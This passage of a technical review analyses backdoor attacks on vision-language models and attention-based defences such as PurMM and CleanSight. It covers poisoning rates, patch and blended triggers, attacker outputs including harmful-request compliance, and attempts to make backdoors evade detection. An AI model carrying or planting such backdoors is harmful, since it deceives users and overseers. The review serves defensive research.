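$$H_{\max}=\alpha\ln\frac{n}{\alpha}$$

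When all attention falls on the trigger ($\alpha=1$), entropy can be at most 1.39 nats for a trigger covering four tokens and 6.36 nats for one covering all 576. Any image has that same 6.36 limit, so a global trigger doesn't force entropy down.

If the model needs to detect only part of a blended picture, as *BackdoorVLM* suggests, attention might gather on that part, and its entropy could still fall. But attention could just as well stay where it is. Suppose the model normally spreads its attention evenly over the 200 tokens of the main object, which gives an entropy of $\ln 200\approx 5.30$. Those tokens already contain a trace of the blended picture, so the model can detect the trigger without moving its attention. If it instead gathers evidence from the whole image, entropy rises towards 6.36.

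*TCAP* tests BYE on such triggers, using ScienceQA with 10% poisoned images. In InternVL2.5, BYE found none of the images with a blended picture, and its F1 was below 10% for three other global triggers. *TCAP* also reports that blended triggers sometimes raised entropy. BYE discards the group with lower entropy, so it can miss these images.

On LLaVA-NeXT, a newer relative of LLaVA-1.5, BYE had a precision of 1.57% and a recall of 14.31% on blended triggers. Given the size of the dataset, these figures mean that it discarded nearly all of the about 5,600 clean examples and kept more than 500 of the 620 poisoned ones. After being retrained on the remaining examples, the model answered none of the normal questions correctly and had an attack success rate of 100%.

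Even patch triggers didn't always lower entropy enough to separate poisoned images from clean ones. BYE's F1 for a patch was 97.9% with InternVL2.5, 25.1% with Qwen3-VL and 6.7% with LLaVA-NeXT. With Qwen3-VL, BYE caught 99.9% of the poisoned images but also discarded about two thirds of the clean ones. The poisoned images had low entropy, so attention may well have collapsed on the trigger, but many clean images had low entropy too. With LLaVA-NeXT, BYE caught only 7.4% of the poisoned images, which is much better evidence against a general collapse than the Qwen3-VL result.

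The change in LLaVA-NeXT could still be confined to a few heads and be hidden by averaging across each layer. *TCAP* gives some reason to think so. Its detector looks for individual heads that change how they divide attention between the system instructions, the image and the question. It reached an F1 of 98.9% for blended triggers in LLaVA-NeXT, but F1 fell to 22.3% when the researchers replaced the selected heads with the average over each layer.

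### Shallow and deep layers

*PurMM* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares attention maps from layers 1, 8, 16, 24 and 32. Its set-up resembles that of Rong and colleagues, with the same two models, LoRA tuning, 10% poisoned images and a black square at the centre, but here the trigger is meant to make the model refuse to answer. Attention on a triggered image looks much like attention on a clean one in the shallow layers, but concentrates on the square in the deeper layers.

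These maps are only examples, and an average for every layer would show more clearly where the change begins. The detector in *TCAP* provides some independent evidence about depth, although it measures attention to the system instructions. On patch triggers, its F1 was 0.2% using only the last two layers and 98.1% using the last four. The change it detects seems to occur late, but not only in the last two layers.

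The layer-by-layer pattern isn't needed to explain how a backdoored model keeps its normal accuracy. Clean images contain no square, so the model could still answer normally on them even if the square attracted attention in every layer. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the pattern does explain it, because the shallow layers go on extracting basic visual features, but the vision encoder has already extracted those features by the time the visual tokens reach the language model.

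Broad attention in the first layer is also unsurprising. No token yet contains information from any other, so the query at the answer position can't depend on the image or the question, and a trigger could attract attention there only through its own key.

Ge and colleagues found a difference in the first layer by comparing models instead of images. They fine-tuned 96 backdoored models and 96 clean controls with matching settings, then measured attention on 200 ordinary photographs without triggers. They scored each model by how well attention entropy distinguished it from the developers' original release, where 0.5 means no difference and 1 means complete separation. The backdoored models averaged 0.966, and every control scored below the cut-off of 0.8. The first layer gave the best detection in 80 of the 96 backdoored models, and the signal weakened quickly in deeper layers.

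The finding in *PurMM* that shallow layers stay normal therefore holds, at most, for the difference between triggered and clean images in one model. Poisoned training can change the first layer's attention on every image, and the trigger can then cause a further change in deeper layers. Ge and colleagues also used different triggers in their attacks, including faint changes across the whole image.

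The first-layer change may be partly a side effect. Ge and colleagues trained one attack with an added penalty to keep first-layer entropy close to normal. The mildest penalty lowered the detection score from 0.906 to 0.874 but left the attack success rate at about 81%, so at least some of the abnormal attention was unnecessary for the backdoor. The strongest penalty lowered the score to 0.813 and the success rate to 70.3%.

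### Removing the tokens that attract attention

*PurMM* is also an intervention. It finds the visual tokens that attract unusual attention, sets their embeddings to zero and runs the model again. The procedure has four steps:

1. In each layer, it averages the attention weights over all heads. For each visual token, it then averages the attention received from all positions that can draw on that token.

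2. It groups the tokens by this value with k-means, a method that puts similar numbers in the same cluster. It marks the cluster with the highest average and combines the marked tokens from all layers.

3. It uses the deeper half of the layers, 17 to 32 in LLaVA, as a reference. A marked token stays on the list only if it lies within the 3-by-3 neighbourhood of a token that one of these layers marked.

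4. It sets the embeddings of the remaining tokens to zero before they enter the language model, which then writes a new answer.

If the deep layers mark only the four central tokens, their neighbourhoods form a 4-by-4 block, so the procedure removes at most 16 of 576 tokens. If only shallow layers mark a token elsewhere in the image, that mark has no effect.

Each cell in the table below gives three results for the poisoned model: with no defence, with a random 20% of visual tokens set to zero, and with *PurMM*. Scores are accuracy for ScienceQA and IconQA, and CIDEr for Flickr30k captions. The last column shows how well the model answers the original question on triggered images, which Jiang and colleagues report for LLaVA.

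| Model and dataset | ASR (%) | Score on clean images | Score on triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, ScienceQA | 99.55 / 99.21 / 0.84 | 87.26 / 84.37 / 84.63 | 0.35 / 0.55 / 83.94 |
| LLaVA, IconQA | 84.40 / 83.06 / 4.04 | 82.30 / 81.92 / 80.07 | 11.11 / 11.84 / 72.56 |
| LLaVA, Flickr30k | 83.00 / 77.80 / 5.40 | 71.23 / 68.77 / 66.22 | 11.23 / 14.32 / 65.37 |
| InternVL, ScienceQA | 97.47 / 97.07 / 8.53 | 97.92 / 95.22 / 90.33 | – |
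| InternVL, IconQA | 93.07 / 92.16 / 31.52 | 97.21 / 93.27 / 93.94 | – |
| InternVL, Flickr30k | 85.50 / 74.10 / 27.30 | 47.84 / 47.05 / 46.19 | – |

In LLaVA, removing the selected tokens nearly always stops the backdoor and restores the normal answer. *TrojVLM* had shown that the trigger's tokens alone can activate a backdoor in BLIP-2. The LLaVA test is close to the reverse experiment, and it suggests that the trigger's tokens are also necessary in that model. Any trace of the square that the encoder carries to distant tokens is usually too weak to activate the backdoor.

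The caption scores are the most convincing part of this result, because a model can answer some multiple-choice questions without the image. With *PurMM*, captions score 65.37 on triggered images and 66.22 on clean ones, so the rest of the image evidently still reaches the language model in usable form.

Removing random tokens is a weak baseline for testing where the backdoor is located. If the trigger covers four tokens, zeroing a fifth of all tokens removes all four in only about 0.2% of images. It removes at least one in about 59% of images, yet the success rate on ScienceQA fell by only 0.34 percentage points, so the backdoor doesn't need every trigger token. A better baseline would remove a compact block of the same size elsewhere in the image.

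*PurMM* removes the cluster of image tokens with the highest attention without first checking whether the image contains a trigger, so clean images lose tokens too. On Flickr30k, this lowered LLaVA's clean caption score more than removing 20% of the tokens at random did. Some of the removed tokens may be attention sinks, but others must have carried useful content.

The attention measure also gives higher values to the top of the image. Tokens near the start of the sequence divide their attention among fewer others, so in a prompt with 35 tokens before the image and 50 after it, perfectly even attention would give the first visual token about three times the value of the last. The method still worked with three triggers at random places in each image, reducing LLaVA's success rate on ScienceQA to 3.57%.

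Without the filter based on deep layers, the caption score on triggered images falls from 65.37 to 47.53. This fits the claim that shallow layers attend to ordinary image content, but leaving out the filter also removes more tokens, which would lower the score regardless of how attention differs between layers. A direct test of the claim would swap the roles of the shallow and deep layers while removing the same number of tokens.

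*PurMM* works less well in InternVL, where up to 31.52% of attacks still succeed. Rong and colleagues note that, unlike LLaVA, other models often downsample or otherwise transform the encoder's output. InternVL may therefore spread information about the square over tokens that the procedure doesn't remove.

### What zeroing an embedding can establish

Setting a visual token to zero changes its content and its ability to attract attention at once. With $t_j=0$, the first layer computes

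$$k_j=t_jW_K=0,\qquad v_j=t_jW_V=0$$

The token's attention score is then zero for every query, so it can no longer stand out. It still receives a little attention but contributes nothing in that layer. From the second layer on, the position can hold information from earlier tokens.

The two-token example from the beginning shows why a successful removal is ambiguous. In its redirected version, the content token (1, 0) has a weight of 0.1 and the trigger token (0, 1) has a weight of 0.9. If zeroing the trigger token also brings the weights back to 0.9 and 0.1, the output becomes

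$$0.9\,(1,0)+0.1\,(0,0)=(0.9,\ 0)$$

Now suppose the weights were normal and poisoning instead changed the trigger token's value from (0, 1) to (0, 9). The output is (0.9, 0.9), which also fires the backdoor. Zeroing the trigger token again gives (0.9, 0). The intervention has the same result whether the trigger worked through the attention it attracted or the content it supplied.

The recovered captions are evidence against one form of overwriting. If poisoning had changed the content token to (1/9, 8/9) before it entered the language model, removing the trigger token would leave an output of (0.1, 0.8). The backdoor would probably still fire, and the image content would still be missing. So in LLaVA with a black square as the trigger, the tokens away from it must enter the language model with most of their content intact.

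Overwriting inside the language model is still possible. The trigger's content could spread to later visual tokens or to the words of the question and replace the information they held. Zeroing the trigger at the input would prevent this.

To separate these explanations, researchers have to leave the trigger's embedding in place and change only the attention it receives.

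## Changing attention directly to switch the backdoor off

Zhang and colleagues ran this kind of test on LLaVA-1.5-7B. They left the trigger in the picture but evened out the attention from the model's answer to different parts of the image, and the backdoor stopped working. They conclude that the trigger's visual tokens activate the backdoor by drawing attention away from the question, which they call "attention stealing". Their work, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, is the strongest experimental evidence so far that backdoors redirect attention. It also includes a defence, CleanSight, that hides the visual tokens receiving the most attention from the model's later layers.

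### Flattening the attention

Let $a_j$ be the attention weight on visual token $j$ from the position where the model writes its answer, and let $\bar a$ be the average of these weights over the image. Flattening by a strength $\lambda$ can be written as

$$a'_j=(1-\lambda)\,a_j+\lambda\,\bar a$$

At $\lambda=0$ nothing changes, and at $\lambda=1$ every visual token gets the same weight. The attack success rate (ASR) dropped quickly as $\lambda$ increased, and at $\lambda=1$ the backdoor no longer worked.

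The two-token example from the beginning, expanded to a realistic number of tokens, shows what this result can rule out. Suppose 4 of 576 visual tokens cover the trigger. Each token's value has two numbers, the first for image content and the second for the attacker's output. Ordinary tokens have the value (1, 0), and trigger tokens have the value (0, 1). The trigger tokens normally receive 10% of the attention paid to the image.

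| What poisoning changed | Output before flattening | Output after flattening |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger tokens now receive 90% of the attention | (0.10, 0.90) | (0.99, 0.01) |
| All ordinary tokens overwritten with (1/9, 8/9) | (0.10, 0.90) | (0.11, 0.89) |
| All ordinary tokens shifted to (1, 8/9) | (0.90, 0.90) | (0.99, 0.89) |
| Trigger tokens lengthened to (0, 9) | (0.90, 0.90) | (0.99, 0.06) |

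Flattening attention barely weakens a signal that is present in every visual token, whether poisoning overwrote the old content or added to it, so the experiment is evidence against both explanations in their simplest form. But the last row is a problem for the redirected-attention explanation, because flattening also stops a backdoor in which poisoning changed only the content of the trigger tokens. Those tokens already received more than an equal share of attention, and flattening removed the excess.

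A fairer test would replace the attention weights with those that a clean fine-tuned control gives to the same triggered image. This would stop the backdoor in the first row but not in the last, where the trigger tokens would keep their 10% of the attention.

Flattening averages attention within the image, so the image's total share stays the same and the question doesn't directly regain any attention in the layer where it is applied. It therefore doesn't test whether the shift of attention away from the question matters. If the backdoor stops anyway, the concentration of attention on certain visual tokens seems to matter more than the loss of attention to the text.

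Zhang and colleagues report only the ASR for this experiment. Flattening could lower the ASR by damaging the model's answers in general, since a damaged model is unlikely to produce the attacker's exact sentence. The result would be more convincing if they also reported answer accuracy at each strength, for both clean and triggered images.

### Blurring and rotating the picture

The same experiment compares flattening with changes to the pixels. Spatial transformations barely lowered the ASR in LLaVA, but they worked better against a backdoored version of the image network CLIP trained from scratch on poisoned data. Zhang and colleagues infer that the backdoor in LLaVA depends on abnormal attention rather than low-level visual features of the trigger.

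The pixel changes in Zhang and colleagues' main experiments leave much of the trigger intact. Their blur mixes 30% of the original image with 70% of a blurred copy, so a faint but sharp version of the trigger remains. Their spatial transformations mirror the image, shrink it and rotate it by up to 126 degrees, which moves a patch trigger but leaves it whole. A backdoor that survives these changes may recognise its trigger in altered form. The pixel changes and the attention flattening also aren't comparable in strength, because complete flattening removes every difference in attention within the image, while a rotated image keeps nearly all of its content.

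Some results show that changing an image's pixels can weaken a backdoor. ZIP, a defence that degrades the image and then restores it with an image-generating model, lowered the attack success rate (ASR) of a warping trigger to between 2% and 7% on all four datasets. It was less effective against the patch trigger, where it left the ASR between 34% and 85%.

Changing the pixels of clean images could even set off a backdoor. One attack, ISSBA, uses a neural network to hide a short text in an image as faint noise. When given spatially transformed clean images from Flickr8k, the model with this backdoor often produced the attacker's sentence, and its CIDEr score fell from 131.5 to 72.4. The distortion presumably produced features that resembled the trigger. The result is hard to explain if the backdoor doesn't depend on visual features.

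### Measuring attention to the image and the question

CleanSight first decides whether an image is likely to contain a trigger. For each attention head, it compares the attention that the latest position pays to the visual tokens with the attention it pays to the words of the question:

$$S=\frac{\sum_{j\in\text{image}}a_j}{\sum_{j\in\text{question}}a_j}$$

Suppose a head normally gives 20% of its attention to the image, 40% to the question and 40% to the system instructions, so $S=0.5$. The trigger's position accounts for one percentage point of the image's share. If the trigger's score rises until its position receives 50% of all attention, every other weight shrinks by the same factor, 0.5/0.99, or about 0.505, because the weights must add up to 1. The image then gets 59.6% in total and the question 20.2%, which makes $S$ about 2.95.

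In this example, attention to the question falls by half, but so does attention to every ordinary part of the image. When attention to the trigger rises, attention to the text generally has to fall, so the fall isn't separate evidence that the model is directing attention away from the question. The ratio can also rise without more attention to the image, if attention moves from the question to the system instructions. Zhang and colleagues do show examples where the image's share of attention increases, for both a patch and a global trigger.

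The detector uses layers 10 to 12 of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Each has 32 heads, so every input gives 96 ratios. CleanSight computes the average $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of each ratio over 200 clean examples and combines the deviations into a single score:

$$d=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{96}\left(\frac{S_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2}$$

It flags an input whose score is above the 99th percentile for clean examples. A typical clean score is close to $\sqrt{96}$, or about 9.8, because each squared deviation averages 1. If the ratios were independent and normally distributed, the cut-off would be about 11.5. If the head in the example has a standard deviation of 0.2, its ratio is now about 12 standard deviations above normal, which would raise the score to about 15.7 even if the other 95 heads deviated by their usual amounts.

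The detector is much more sensitive to a change in a few heads if it keeps each head's ratio separate instead of averaging them. Zhang and colleagues found that the separate ratios distinguished triggered from clean inputs almost perfectly in most layers, particularly layers 10 to 24, and did better than the average.

The ratio also works for triggers spread over the whole image, which the entropy test in BYE often failed on. A blended picture could raise attention to all visual tokens together, which would increase $S$ without changing how attention is distributed within the image.

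The baseline comes from running clean images through the backdoored model, so it doesn't show how an unpoisoned model would treat images with a trigger. Ge and colleagues found that poisoning distorts attention even on ordinary images, so this baseline may be abnormal. Measuring $S$ for triggered images in a control model fine-tuned on clean data would show how much of the rise is due to poisoning.

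### Masking the most attended tokens

When CleanSight flags an input, it looks at the attention weights in layer 12. It selects every visual token that receives a weight above a threshold $\tau$ from at least one head:

$$\Omega=\{\,j\in\text{image}:\max_h a_j^{(h)}>\tau\,\}$$

CleanSight lets the model attend to suspicious tokens in the first 12 layers. In all later layers, it adds a large negative number to these tokens' attention scores, which makes their attention weights practically zero. PurMM instead empties suspicious tokens before they enter the language model.

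In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues tuned only the adapter, on 3,000 examples of which half contained a trigger. They used two datasets of questions, VQAv2 and OKVQA, and two of captioned photographs, COCO and Flickr8k. The attacker's sentence was "You have been hacked lol." In four attacks it replaced the normal answer. In the other two, TrojVLM and VLOOD, the model inserts it into an otherwise normal answer. The results for VQAv2 were:

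| Attack | Trigger | ASR, no defence | ASR, spatial changes | ASR, ZIP | ASR, CleanSight | Clean score, no defence | Clean score, CleanSight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | Patch | 100% | 82.8% | 80.5% | 0% | 62.9 | 62.6 |
| Blended | Faint second picture | 100% | 97.7% | 84.8% | 0% | 67.1 | 68.4 |
| ISSBA | Hidden text | 98.8% | 100% | 74.2% | 0% | 65.5 | 63.0 |
| WaNet | Slight warping | 100% | 92.6% | 7.0% | 0% | 68.1 | 68.1 |
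| TrojVLM | Patch | 100% | 89.8% | 85.9% | 3.1% | 68.4 | 65.5 |
| VLOOD | Patch | 100% | 93.4% | 95.3% | 0% | 53.7 | 65.0 |

Across all four datasets, the ASR was 92% to 100% without a defence and at most 4.8% with CleanSight. Most of the reported rates are multiples of 1/256, which suggests 256 test images. If so, a measured rate of 0% could still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%.

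Most scores on clean images changed little, though the VLOOD model's CIDEr score on Flickr8k fell from 104.2 to 85.9. These scores mainly reflect the detector's accuracy, because CleanSight acts only on images it flags. When the researchers masked tokens in every input, the clean VQAv2 score was between 52.5 and 54.3 for the three attacks they tested, about 9 to 14 points lower than with the detector.

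The result also holds when far fewer than half the examples are poisoned. With 10% poisoned, masking cut the patch's attack success rate from 98.8% to 0%. With 1% poisoned, or 30 examples, masking cut the success rate from 100% to 0%, and the detector still found at least 97% of triggered inputs for the patch, the blended picture and the hidden text. At 0.1%, no backdoor formed.

CleanSight also worked in other models. It reduced the ASR to 0% for all three triggers tested in a larger LLaVA with 13 billion parameters, in InstructBLIP and in Qwen2-VL. It did the same in four sizes of Qwen3-VL, from 2 to 32 billion parameters, where clean scores fell by at most 2.6 points. When Zhang and colleagues planted the backdoor in LLaVA with LoRA, the defence reduced the ASR from 98–100% to 0–5.1%. LoRA may change the attention matrices, so the backdoor apparently depends on attention to visual tokens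 whether poisoning changes those matrices or only the adapter. Backdoors trained to avoid abnormal attention mostly failed against CleanSight as well.

### How many tokens the mask removes

These results are good evidence that a few trigger tokens activate the backdoor only if the mask removes just those tokens. That is doubtful because Zhang and colleagues set the default threshold $\tau$ to 0.0001. If 576 tokens shared all of a head's attention equally, each would receive 1/576, or about 0.0017, which is well above the threshold.

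The visual tokens normally receive only part of the attention, but this has little effect on how many are masked. A token is left unmasked only if all 32 heads give it less than 0.0001 of their attention. If a head spreads its attention evenly over the image, all 576 tokens exceed that threshold once the image gets more than 5.8% of the head's total.

The mask could still be small if attention is extremely concentrated. Suppose every head gives 60% of its attention to the image and 95% of that to nine trigger tokens. The remaining 567 tokens would receive about 0.00005 each, so only the trigger tokens would exceed the threshold. But if even one head spread its attention more evenly, the mask would remove most of the image. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many tokens the mask removes.

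In InstructBLIP, the mask would probably remove almost everything at this threshold, because the model passes only 32 visual tokens to the language model. Even if those tokens received just 10% of a head's attention, their average weight would be about 0.003, thirty times the threshold.

Zhang and colleagues also tried other thresholds on VQAv2, masking only inputs they knew were triggered. At about 0.001, the ASR was already close to zero for all triggers, although the blended picture needed a slightly lower value than the others. Fewer tokens exceed this threshold, but it is still below 1/576.

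For comparison, they replaced the selected tokens with a random 90% of all visual tokens. The ASR stayed at 100% for the patch and the blended picture and at 98.8% for the hidden text. They take this as evidence that the choice of tokens matters. (The clean score stayed high in this test too, but the detector was still on, so few clean images would have lost any tokens.)

Removing a random 90% of all tokens never stopped the patch backdoor from working, which is surprising if the backdoor depends only on the tokens at the patch's position. The patch is 30 pixels wide and sits in the upper left corner, so it covers at most nine visual tokens at LLaVA's resolution. Random removal at that rate would remove all nine in about 38% of images.

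If any one of $k$ tokens is enough to activate the backdoor, random removal stops it only by taking out all $k$, which happens with a probability of about $0.9^k$. This falls below 1% once $k$ reaches 44. If the model needs several of these tokens together, the number must be higher. Dozens of visual tokens therefore seem to carry the trigger's signal by the time the random removal happens.

PurMM, by contrast, stopped a backdoor by removing a small group of tokens near the trigger. Timing may explain the difference, because PurMM acts before the first layer, when most of the signal is still at the trigger's position. The random removal presumably happens after layer 12, like CleanSight's masking. By then, nearly all the other visual tokens have been able to attend to a patch in the upper left corner in many layers.

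Zhang and colleagues show example maps in which attention peaks on the trigger. These maps fit this account too, because the tokens with the most attention can lie on the trigger while a low threshold also removes tokens with less attention that have picked up its signal.

The experiments lack a control that masks the same number of tokens at random. If the attention-based mask removes 99% of the 576 visual tokens, it leaves about six, whereas random removal of 90% leaves 58. This difference alone might explain the different results. Another useful test would mask all the visual tokens after layer 12. If that stopped the backdoor and restored the normal answer, there would be no need to select tokens by attention.

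This is a realistic possibility because normal answers may no longer need the image at that point. Zhang and colleagues chose their layers using a study by Zhi Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, *Cross-Modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025). That study blocked attention between the image and the text in different layers and measured how much worse the answers became. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the image began to influence the text at around layer 10 and did so most strongly between layers 12 and 14. Masking after layer 12 could therefore leave many normal answers intact, because much of the image information they depend on has already reached the words of the question. The backdoor may still depend on attention to the visual tokens in later layers.

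Zhang and colleagues report that a moderate threshold restores the normal answers on triggered VQAv2 images. Captions would be a harder test, but their main tables include caption results only for clean images.

### Selecting tokens without using attention

Masking can also work when attention plays no part in choosing the tokens. Wan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that start with a blank answer and fill in its words over several rounds. They selected the visual tokens to which the output was most sensitive. Their score for token $i$ is

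$$s_i=\tfrac12\,\Delta e_i^{\top}J_i^{\top}F J_i\,\Delta e_i$$

Here $\Delta e_i$ is the difference between the token and a blank one, $J_i$ describes how the scores for possible output words respond to a small change in the token, and $F$ accounts for how probable those words are. The result approximates how much the model's predictions would change if the token were blank.

Masking more of these tokens sharply reduced the ASR in three backdoored versions of LLaDA-V. With 45% of them masked, the models kept about 89% to 91% of their original scores on MMMU, a test with images and questions from university subjects.

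This makes successful masking weaker evidence that the backdoor redirects attention. The tokens that most affect the output may well receive a lot of attention, but they could be influential because of their content. Any method that finds the tokens the backdoor depends on should be able to stop it by masking them.

Wan and colleagues also show why a change in ASR is hard to interpret without measuring the quality of the answers. When they masked about 75% of the visual tokens in a model whose backdoor made it refuse, the ASR rose again slightly. They suggest that the model had lost so much of the image that it would have refused even without the backdoor. The same loss would lower the ASR of a backdoor with an unusual target sentence, such as "I have been hacked", because a model that lacks image information is unlikely to output that sentence by default.

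### When the answer changes inside the model

Zhang and colleagues also examined how the answer develops from layer to layer, using a method called the logit lens. A language model normally converts the hidden state of its last layer into a probability for each possible next word. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers:

$$p^{\ell}=\mathrm{softmax}(W_U h^{\ell})$$

Here $h^{\ell}$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$ at the position where the answer begins, and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns hidden states into word scores. In the published example, the correct answer is "Yes" and the attacker's sentence begins with "You".

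Without a trigger, the model's preference for "Yes" grows steadily from layer 11 to layer 32. With a trigger, the model gradually switches to "You" between layers 24 and 32. CleanSight largely restores the normal pattern, apart from a small dip in layers 28 and 29. The attention difference is clear from about layer 10, but the attacker's word overtakes the correct one only in much later layers.

The late switch is some evidence against early overwriting. If poisoning had erased the image content from the visual tokens, the correct answer probably wouldn't lead in the middle layers. However, "Yes" may lead for many yes-or-no questions even when the model doesn't use the image. Questions with less predictable answers, such as what colour a bicycle is, would be a better test, especially if the researchers asked the same question about several images.

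The logit lens can also miss information. Middle layers don't have to represent an answer in the form that $W_U$ decodes, so the trigger's signal may be present at the answer position many layers before "You" becomes likely.

One could take the analysis further by measuring what each part of a layer contributes to the switch. Let $u_{\text{You}}$ and $u_{\text{Yes}}$ be the rows of $W_U$ for the two words. If one leaves aside the normalisation before the output, layer $\ell$ changes the difference between their scores by

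$$(u_{\text{You}}-u_{\text{Yes}})\cdot(z^{\ell}+m^{\ell})$$

where $z^{\ell}$ is what attention adds to the hidden state and $m^{\ell}$ is what the feed-forward step adds. If most of the change after layer 24 came from attention to visual tokens, the model would still be reading the signal from the image at that stage. If it came from the feed-forward steps, the model would be turning a signal it had already collected into words.

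Starting the mask at different layers would test this directly. If a mask starting at layer 24 still stopped the backdoor, the backdoor would depend on information that the model takes from the visual tokens in the last nine layers. If the mask had to start by layer 16, the signal would reach the text earlier and take effect later.

### Answers that ignore the question

If a trigger draws attention away from the question, the question's wording should affect the answer less. Rong, Huang and colleagues, several of whom also worked on BYE, tested this in LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL2.5-8B in *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model* (2026). They fine-tuned both models with LoRA on data in which 10% of the examples were poisoned. The trigger was a patch or a blended picture, and the attacker's target answer was a refusal.

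In LLaVA, they first measured how much of the attention from the answer went to the image. This share was consistently higher across the layers for a triggered example than for a clean one, which supports Zhang and colleagues' finding under a different training method and a more typical poisoning rate.

They then replaced every token of the question with a random one. For clean images, the answers changed and the models became less certain of their next words. For triggered images, the models gave the same refusal with about the same confidence. Rong and colleagues turned this into a detector that checks for repeated phrases and stable confidence. It reduced the ASR from 91–100% to at most 0.3%, with almost no change in clean accuracy. So in nearly all successful attacks, the trigger was enough to produce the refusal without a meaningful question.

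This doesn't show that the change in attention makes the model ignore the question. All the poisoned examples had the same answer whatever the question was, so training rewarded the model for ignoring it. The model would also learn to ignore the question if the backdoor worked through overwriting or an additive shift.

Backdoors that insert a sentence into a normal answer should behave differently, because the model still has to answer the question. TrojVLM, which works this way, was usually the hardest attack for CleanSight to stop, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because preserving the normal answer may require a smaller shift in attention. VLOOD also inserts a sentence, but its ASR after masking was at most 2.2%. Replacing the questions in both attacks would show whether the inserted sentence is independent of the question's wording even when the rest of the answer depends on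 it.

Researchers could test whether lost attention causes the insensitivity by restoring the question's normal share of attention in a triggered input while leaving the pattern within the image unchanged. If the model still gave the attacker's answer, the loss of attention to the question would be a by-product.

### Why a necessary route need not be where the backdoor is stored

Masking a token blocks its content as well as the attention to it, just as setting the token to zero does. CleanSight therefore shows that the backdoor in these models depends on attention to some visual tokens after layer 12. Zhang and colleagues are right to call this a causal result, but it doesn't show that a change in attention is what poisoning added to the model.

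Even if blocking attention to the visual tokens switches a backdoor off, that doesn't show that the backdoor is stored in the attention weights. The same block would stop the model from describing a bicycle normally, if it still needed the image at that point, and that wouldn't show that the bicycle was stored there either.

The attacker's choice of output is another reason to look beyond attention. Suppose two attackers poison copies of the same model with the same patch, but one trains it to output "You have been hacked lol." and the other trains it to refuse. Both models could pay the same attention to the patch and still give different answers. When only the adapter is trainable, the difference has to come from the content of the visual tokens.

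Attention may still matter, because the trigger's content may be too weak to change the answer until the model gives it an unusually large weight. In that case, the backdoor needs both the content and the extra attention. But the experiments don't show that the trigger works through attention instead of visual features.

Zhang and colleagues only remove or flatten attention, so their experiments can't show whether the abnormal pattern is sufficient to activate the backdoor. Researchers could test this by taking an image without a trigger and giving the upper left corner the same attention that it receives when the patch is there. If attention alone activates the backdoor, the model should produce the attacker's sentence. If it still answers normally, the content of the trigger tokens is also necessary.

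Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on CleanSight, later looked for the backdoor in the adapter. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, they point out that defences applied while the model is running leave the backdoor in its weights. They removed a few directions from the changes fine-tuning made to the adapter, and the ASR fell to almost zero without any intervention on attention.

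## Adapter weights and embeddings before and after poisoning

If fine-tuning changes only the adapter, everything the backdoor added must be in the difference between the adapter's weights before and after tuning. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, that difference consists of two matrices and two bias vectors, which is small enough to analyze directly. *ProjLens* uses this analysis to support its proposal of an additive shift. It suggests that every image gets a shared shift towards the attacker's output and that a trigger makes the shift stronger.

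They planted four backdoors, each in a separate copy of the adapter:

| Behaviour | Training data | Trigger | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to answer | VQAv2 questions | Faint noise over the whole image | 91.8% |
| Add a fixed phrase to the caption | Flickr30k captions | Green patch of 14 by 14 pixels, always in the same place | 98.3% |
| Describe a flying pink elephant | COCO captions | Small icon at a random place | 97.0% |
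| Comply with harmful requests | VLBreakBench, a set of harmful requests with images | Oil-painting style | 82.0% |

The backdoored models mostly kept their other abilities. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture, three of the four backdoored models scored within 2 points of the original model's 80.2%. The model trained to comply with harmful requests fell to 62.5%. The four backdoors differ in data, trigger and behaviour, so any of these could explain an unusual result from one of them.

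### Probing for the trigger

*ProjLens* detects triggers from averaged visual tokens using a probe, a small three-layer network. The probe's data consists of clean images and triggered copies of them. *ProjLens* also probes two backdoors that failed to form because the trigger was too small or too faint. The accuracy column below is calculated from precision and recall, assuming that half of the images had a trigger.

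| Backdoor | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 82.3% | 89.3% | 85.7% | 85% | 91.8% |
| Added phrase | 81.7% | 82.6% | 82.1% | 82% | 98.3% |
| Pink elephant | 70.1% | 71.9% | 71.0% | 71% | 97.0% |
| Harmful requests | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98% | 82.0% |
| Refusal, patch of 7 by 7 pixels (failed) | 63.0% | 11.5% | 19.4% | 52% | 1.5% |
| Refusal, faint local noise (failed) | 46.9% | 69.9% | 56.1% | 45% | 7.7% |

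The two failed backdoors have very different F1 scores, but the probe's accuracy was close to chance for both. F1 depends on how often a probe answers "triggered", and a probe that always gave this answer would score 67%. The pink elephant's F1 of 71% is therefore only slightly better than this baseline, although an accuracy of 71% is still above chance.

The researchers conclude that a backdoor can form only if the adapter turns the trigger into a separable feature. The pink elephant trigger fits this conclusion less well, because the backdoor worked in 97% of triggered images but the probe missed more than a quarter of them. However, the language model receives each token separately, while the probe receives only the average of all the tokens, in which a small icon nearly disappears. A weak probe result is therefore little evidence of what the language model can detect. *Excess Separability*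 (2026), a paper on detecting whether a model saw test questions in training, notes more generally that a negative result is only weak evidence of absence.

It is also unclear whether tuning helped make the triggers separable. The encoder was frozen, so any trace of a trigger in its output was there before tuning, and oil paintings would probably look different from photographs in almost any encoder's output. The failed triggers were small or faint, so they may barely have changed the encoder's output. The researchers probed only the tuned adapters. Running the same probe on the original adapter would show how much of the separation existed before poisoning.

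A three-layer network can also learn a lot by itself, and *ProjLens* does not use a control task to check for this. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes training the same probe on a task it can solve only by memorising, such as one with random labels. A good probe does well on the real task and badly on the control. In the paper's tests on parts of speech, simple linear probes met this standard better than multilayer probes with similar accuracy.

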